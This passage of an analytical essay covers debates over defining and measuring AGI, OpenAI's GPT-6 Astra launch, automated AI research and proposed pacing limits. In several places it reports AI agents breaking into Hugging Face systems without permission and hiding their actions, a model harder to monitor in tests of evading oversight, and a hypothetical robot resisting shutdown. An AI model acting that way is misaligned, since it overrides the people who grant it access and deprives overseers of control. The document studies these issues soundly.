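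Both methods assume that categories of human ability also suit machines, but Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports a reason to doubt this. People who lose language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, so language is a separate ability in humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who declared in 2023 that AGI already existed, says that language and reasoning are not clearly separated in language models. If he is right, scoring ten abilities separately could count some of a model's strengths twice and misdescribe some of its weaknesses.

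### How efficiently a system learns

In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by a list of abilities. His measure takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much it practised and how different the new task is from the practice. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 5 rounds and the other after 500, a test of skill would rate them equally. On Chollet's measure, the first is more intelligent, provided that neither had played similar games before.

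His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. In the first two versions, a system sees a few examples of one pattern of coloured squares turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new pattern. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the foundation that runs the tests, reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private puzzles. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people solved. "Easy for humans" is therefore slightly generous, since a puzzle could qualify even if eight out of ten people failed it.

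The foundation's 2025 competition also limited how much computing an entry could use. The winning entry scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Cost matters when measuring efficiency because a program that tries millions of possible rules may find the right one without learning much.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the games test whether a system can explore to get information, build a model of how the game works, decide what the goal is, and plan how to reach it while correcting its mistakes.

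These games measure how quickly a system learns once it starts playing. They can't easily account for what it learned in training, which Chollet's definition also includes. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted by Musser, argues that a truly intelligent machine would reason much better than a person after reading far less. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet could finish every game and still be an inefficient learner.

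### Whether humans are the right yardstick

A more radical criticism is that both approaches depend on an exaggerated idea of how general humans are. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that people are specialists in whatever helped their ancestors survive, and feel general only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who seems good at chess because other people are so much worse. An ordinary chess program, which is no longer particularly difficult to write, plays far better than he does.

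Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning the ability to learn to outperform humans at any important human task and to take on tasks that humans can't do. Like Chollet, they would measure how fast a system adapts. But someone would still have to decide which tasks are important, and the first half of the definition still compares machines with people.

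Their argument is persuasive against the word "general" but weaker against comparing AI with humans, at least for safety. Human ability may be an arbitrary point on the scale of possible intelligence, as Ben Goertzel tells Musser, but people have to supervise AI systems. Whether a system can do things that its supervisors cannot follow depends on how its abilities compare with theirs.

### What the scores leave out

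Neither kind of score appears to have redirected safety research. None of the companies' safety frameworks requires a safeguard when a model reaches a score such as 80 out of 100 or finishes a set of games.

One reason is that the scores describe what a system can do and not what it tends to do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* leaves out questions such as how willing a system is to take risks and how well its behaviour fits human values, though it calls them critical for decisions about releasing the system. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same limit, although several of its authors are known for their work on AI risk. One of them, Steve Omohundro, described a chess-playing robot that would have a reason to resist being switched off. The robot's behaviour came from its goal, and two systems with identical scores could have very different goals.

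The scores could still be useful to safety researchers, because memory and efficient learning both affect how much a system changes after its developer has tested it. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan deferred the problem of goal drift on the grounds that existing models learned too little while in use. A rising score for long-term memory storage would be a reason to revisit it. A system that learns quickly might also pick up a dangerous skill that it lacked during testing. But a developer could monitor either change without deciding whether the system was an AGI.

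### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been playing down the term "AGI" for more than a year. Fortune (2025) reported that he had called it "not a super-useful term" on CNBC that summer. In December 2025, Windows Central quoted him as saying on a podcast that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had contained a definition since 2018. He went further on the first episode of the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term".

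Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At a briefing for journalists, Greg Brockman said that people looking back in a few years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

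When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

Some reports made Brockman's claim sound more official than it was. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed it to the company and linked it to the charter's definition. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, omitted his qualifications. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI had once defined AGI by its ability to do "all" economically valuable work, a much more demanding standard than the charter's "most". Android Authority correctly distinguished Brockman's view from the company's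 position, reporting that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

Brockman gave the fullest account of his view in an interview with Stratechery, recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but he was less sure which model had begun it. It might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one, and he expected the technology to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among them. He had once imagined a single moment that everyone would recognise, but said it had not happened that way. Some reports attribute a firmer sentence, "For me personally, I do think we're there", to this interview, but it does not appear there. He probably said it at the briefing. The claim was one executive's opinion, which he stated with varying confidence and never tied to a test.

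Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was less guarded, saying after the launch that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia benefits from enthusiasm about AI, as Brockman's company does, which is a reason to ask what evidence he had in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition of AGI, a test for it or the amount of evidence that would be enough.

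Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang by citing ten very different tasks that he had proposed with Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The two had agreed that a system able to do at least eight of them would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, and both standards require much more breadth than success in a few fields.

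Marcus's reply at least made the disagreement testable. An expert interviewed by ACS doubted that any list of tests could settle it. She said AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem", because a high score shows only that a system did well on that test. This is a fair objection to treating one score as proof, but it is weaker against a varied set of tests that people have agreed on beforehand, which would leave much less room to argue over what the results showed.

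### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which is associated with the annual AGI conferences, published its comparison a week after the launch. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, so it compared Astra against many of the tests researchers had suggested. These included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test and measures of how long a system can work alone.

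Astra had no results for some of these tests, so the comparison uses earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Astra's results on the other tests were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 57.9 percent on a test of working at the command line.

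The society also considered a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases, which OpenAI disclosed at about the same time. According to OpenAI, a more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The society therefore counted the result as evidence of what OpenAI could build, not of what Astra could do. That distinction might not matter under the charter's definition, which refers to "systems".

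Astra's most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. A game takes many moves, and the model receives the state of the game in a series of separate requests. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the other harness, built around OpenAI's own system, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

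A player might work out after twenty moves that a door opens only if she touches the red switch before the blue one. If she then loses her memory and her notes say only "switches open door", she has to rediscover the order, whereas if she still had her earlier reasoning she could go straight through. The 37-percentage-point gap therefore largely measures how much Astra loses when it has to rely on notes, which is also relevant to Brockman's view that the form of memory is a detail.

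OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure, which reasonably describes what the model can do with software designed for it. The lower figure is better for comparing companies, because every model can use the standard harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, but concedes that better software will make a model seem more intelligent, much as a calculator might for a person.

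Even the higher score would not establish that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize warned that a near-perfect score on these games would not by itself prove AGI. It did find that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, which is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Goertzel, who has argued for decades that machines will surpass people, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

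### What the claim set in motion

The claim seems to have had no direct effect inside OpenAI. The AGI clause no longer tied Microsoft's payments to such a claim, and the charter's promise to assist a rival applies only before AGI. OpenAI had slowed Astra's release and restricted its strongest hacking abilities, but Fried reports that it did so because of the "Critical" cybersecurity rating.

Facing questions about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, Altman told Axios (2026) that progress on alignment and safety would probably determine the company's pace from then on. He still used the term he had dismissed, telling customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing". Brockman came closest to connecting the label with safety. He said in the Stratechery interview that the new era required higher standards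 for safety, security and alignment alongside capability, and that these were almost becoming the bottleneck. He added that OpenAI had always believed in advancing them together, so he was describing what he saw as existing policy.

The clearest new task for safety researchers was to improve monitoring, and it came from test results. Fried reports that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that OpenAI called this a serious decline. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested monitoring activity inside the model as well as its written reasoning, or finding ways to make it write down more of its reasoning. Researchers would have needed to do this work even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

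The claim that AGI had arrived had no legal effect. Constantin notes that the American review of new models before release is voluntary and is not an approval, while Europe has no check before release. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would have applied to Astra whether or not it was called AGI.

The immediate effect among researchers was another round of argument about tests. The AGI Society's comparison, a response to the public claim, usefully separated what Astra had done from what earlier or unreleased models had done. There is no sign that the claim led anyone to start a new programme of safety research.

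### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted this sort of anticlimax. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argued that a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses, policymakers and safety researchers no reason to act differently. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect from it, such as rapid economic growth or a loss of human control.
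2. A definition that people can apply when a system appears has to describe the system itself.
3. The system's effects depend heavily on what people do with it. Companies have to reorganise their work, and somebody has to decide how much access and authority to give it.
4. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show that the effects are about to follow, and people can recognise a transformative system only in retrospect.

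They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious from the first explosion. If AGI were a similar event, people would not need to debate whether it had happened.

By November 2026, they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and called the technology transformative. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they still argued that changes in people and organisations would largely determine how fast its effects arrived. They also described a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. That gap fits Astra's results fairly well. They mainly recommended reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which can be done without first deciding whether AGI has arrived.

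Other researchers think the threshold does matter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that a system with all human cognitive abilities would mark a "historic moment" and make many new applications possible. Morris and colleagues expected the most extreme risks to appear at about the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults. If that is right, developers should become much more careful within some range of general ability, even if nobody can say exactly where it begins.

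The break-in at Hugging Face poses a problem for the third step of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because it shows that people don't always choose to give a system its power. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems without anyone deciding to grant it. But they did so with one skill, hacking, and might have done it just as well if they had been very bad at most other things. The incident is therefore a good reason to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker reason to care about AGI as a whole.

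The September claim also had so few consequences partly because of its timing. A threshold matters if people attach consequences to it, as they do to an eighteenth birthday, even when nothing about the person changes that day. Until April 2026, a formal declaration of AGI could have cost Microsoft its share of OpenAI's revenue, so a year before the Astra launch, an executive would have had good reason to avoid the subject. Kapoor and Narayanan were right that Brockman's words gave people little to act on, but that was because OpenAI and Microsoft had removed the main consequence five months earlier.

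Siegler, a technology writer, found OpenAI's use of the term disappointingly flippant. He was more interested in the fact that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. If that kind of work accelerated, he wrote, it would arguably matter far more than a declaration of AGI.

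## Automated research and superintelligence as the new lines, 2025–2026

By late 2026, most people who wanted AI development to slow down or stop at some point set that point at superintelligence or at AI that can do AI research, and few set it at AGI. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different limit, based on a score for how well a model predicts text.

### The feedback argument

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion began with a machine that was better than people at every intellectual activity. The current version needs only a system that is good at AI research, even if it is bad at everything else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point, a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. The argument goes roughly as follows:

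1. Building a leading model takes engineering, such as writing code, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them.
2. AI systems already do some of this work faster than people.
3. A better system can do more of it, so the next model arrives sooner or is more capable.
4. If AI eventually does all of the work, progress depends mainly on computing power and no longer on how fast people can think.

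The safety worry is that faults could build up in the same way. An occasionally misaligned model might pass the problem on to its successor, where it could be more frequent and harder to understand, and people would have less time to notice it.

Any people who remain in the research process limit its speed. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and checking the results. If AI does the first part ten times faster and people still do the rest, the project takes 28 days. If AI did the first part instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already encountered it, as its engineers struggle to review code as fast as its AI model, Claude, can write it.

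A lot therefore depends on whether AI can take over the last 20 days. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 work sessions in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 64 percent. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

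Claude did much better when people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on much the same problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

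### Automated research in company policies

AI companies had already included automated AI research in their safety policies, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, but their 2025 versions set different thresholds for it. Google DeepMind included a level at which AI could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. This resembles Nilsson's employment test, applied to a single occupation. Anthropic's upper threshold was two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's Critical level could be reached through either a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained pace at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

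In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. The scale builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which breaks the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how much of it existing AI can automate. Epoch AI drew up the list because forecasters were extending trends in things that are easy to measure, which, it pointed out, does not show how close AI is to doing AI research.

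The 26 percent figure is rough. Claude may have judged its own work generously, and the result depends on how much of a task AI must do to count as leading it. The figure is also a share of the work, so it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. METR studied speed more directly from inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

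If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That fits Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The estimate of twice the old pace can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one, because METR used a later period for comparison than the policy did.

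Other evidence suggests that models still fall short of human researchers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although two of the six had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

This threshold requires ways to measure AI's part in research and to supervise AI systems that do research, and both have received money and staff. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* reports that the UK AI Security Institute paid Epoch AI to ask researchers what they expected. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found that they thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic now also measures how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its computing power, and it plans to let evaluators from several outside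 organisations work inside the company. Much of this would probably have happened anyway once AI began to do so much of the work, but a company that promises to act when progress reaches a certain rate has an additional reason to measure that rate.

### Superintelligence in a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do it "safely and controllably". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In March 2026 a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement in support of a moratorium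 on building AI data centres.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further on 3 September, when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. In their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways, either of which is enough:

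- The system's abilities match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or people could easily modify it so that they would.
- The system is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

The first part of the bill's definition is much broader than the 2025 statement's. A system need only match people on "a broad range" of tasks, while the statement requires it to significantly outperform them on essentially all tasks. Despite its title, the bill therefore uses something closer to a definition of AGI, and a fairly undemanding one. The phrase about easy modification broadens it further. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one piece of connecting software than with another, and changing that software could well count as an easy modification.

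In November 2026, the magazine Reason published an article headlined "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". Its objection seems right about the first part of the definition, since many people would accept that the best existing models match humans on a broad range of tasks. Supporters of a ban might reply that existing models are already dangerous enough to justify one. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the announcement cited the break-in at Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and some tried to hide what they were doing. But people who signed a statement about superintelligence may not have wanted to ban present systems.

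The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands, which would make corrigibility, an old worry, a legal test. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress. If it passes, the debate over superintelligence will have produced a limit on automated research.

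The bill has not become law, and there is no clear sign that either it or the statement has led to new funding or teams for safety research. Such a ban would need tests of whether a system can resist shutdown or seize power. Researchers had begun work on such tests by 2023, for other reasons.

### Defining a ban by outcome or by combination

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues that such a rule is useless because nobody can show that a system falls under the ban until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it. She compares this with nuclear treaties, which limit things that inspectors can measure, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, rather than banning "weapons that might end humanity".

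TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like* questioned whether vague definitions would really make a ban unworkable, since the law uses them all the time. Hernandez answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. She also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, much as they avoid tax without breaking the law, especially if the only penalty is a fine.

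This objection only partly applies to the second part of the Sanders–Casar definition, which depends on what a system could do, so in principle a regulator could act before any disaster. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so the regulator would have to rely on lesser abilities as evidence. Hernandez suggests thresholds for abilities such as self-replication, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. These are more practical, though still much harder to measure than plutonium, and she warns that policymakers who find them too difficult will fall back on limits on computing power.

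In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, interprets AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and sees the main danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Some existing systems have only some of these properties. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but only predicts the structure of proteins. A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. The chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost anything but did little by themselves.

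Aguirre would apply stricter rules to systems strong in two of these properties than to those strong in one. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems strong in all three, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Caps on computing power would block the most powerful systems. He proposed a training cap of 10^27 operations, a hundred times the figure at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

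His scheme has an advantage over a ban on general intelligence, because a company could still sell a highly intelligent and versatile system without autonomy. Morris and colleagues had made a similar point by grading autonomy separately. But AI companies have since worked hard to add autonomy. The best models of late 2026 are general and often work alone on long tasks, so a rule meant to prevent a future system would now restrict products that people already use.

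### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their concern was the feedback loop created when AI is used to develop AI, so they did not mention a date for AGI or ask anyone to decide whether it had arrived.

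Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

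The waiting period matters more as research speeds up. If a new model takes 120 days to build, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days, which is less than double. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Developers could keep working with their older models in the meantime, so the real delay would be smaller. But the stronger model would sit unused, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a company that broke the rule could then move ahead very quickly.

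Rivals must be able to verify any agreement to slow down. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued might gain the lead. An agreement must also specify what starts a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic's research institute has promised to work on systems to support such agreements. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests that the United States might persuade China to ban recursive self-improvement by offering it equal access to the world's supply of computer chips in return.

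### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November, to limit how far AI may exceed people, needs a measure that competing companies can share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had suggested one eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The formula is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

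- N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the test text.
- pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i.
- Σ ln pᵢ adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities.
- exp reverses the logarithm. Without this last step, the result is the "loss", which researchers use more often.

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely options. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/32 also has a perplexity of 8, because the formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

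OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki wants developers to set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specified milestone.

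Perplexity applies only to "pretraining", in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and developers measure it before the later stage of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't compare models with people, so somebody would still have to work out how much superiority over people each score represents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer therefore can't say in advance which abilities a particular limit on perplexity would prevent.

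*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers. Suppose two models each answer two questions with two possible answers. One model gives the right answer a probability of 49 percent both times, so it assigns the wrong answer a higher probability on both questions, yet its perplexity is about 2.0. The other gives the right answers 90 and 10 percent, so it gets one question right, but its perplexity is about 3.3.

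### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

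| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz found the same problem in OpenAI's data, where GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4 almost three years earlier, so most of the company's progress came from training after pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on advanced AI relied too much on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

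Kaplan also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reward hacking is one reason to take that risk seriously.

His other objection is that companies could manipulate the score. In a deliberately silly example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, making its perplexity infinite, but would remain almost as useful as before. The company could then claim to be nowhere near the limit. An auditor would catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

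Scores from different companies are not currently comparable, because each company uses its own code for the test. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 10 tokens and the other into 20. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is about 2.8. Calculating the score per character would remove the difference in this example. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test.

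They accept most of the other criticisms but still favour a limit. They think that omitting reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, since a first standard could make it easier to add others. They would also like to limit the discovery of better training methods, because companies could otherwise save these up and use them all at once when the limit ended. Pachocki's proposal leaves room for additions, since it mentions measurements besides perplexity. Kaplan would combine several measurements, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

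The best available estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress comes from models that anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the leading open models did overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. But the estimate comes from a period when companies were free to improve pretraining. If they had to put all their effort into later stages, as Kaplan expects, progress could be faster than this.

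Ivanov, Larsen and colleagues, and Kaplan all published responses to Pachocki's essay within two weeks. The proposed threshold clearly prompted new research, although so far that research is about whether the threshold is a good one.
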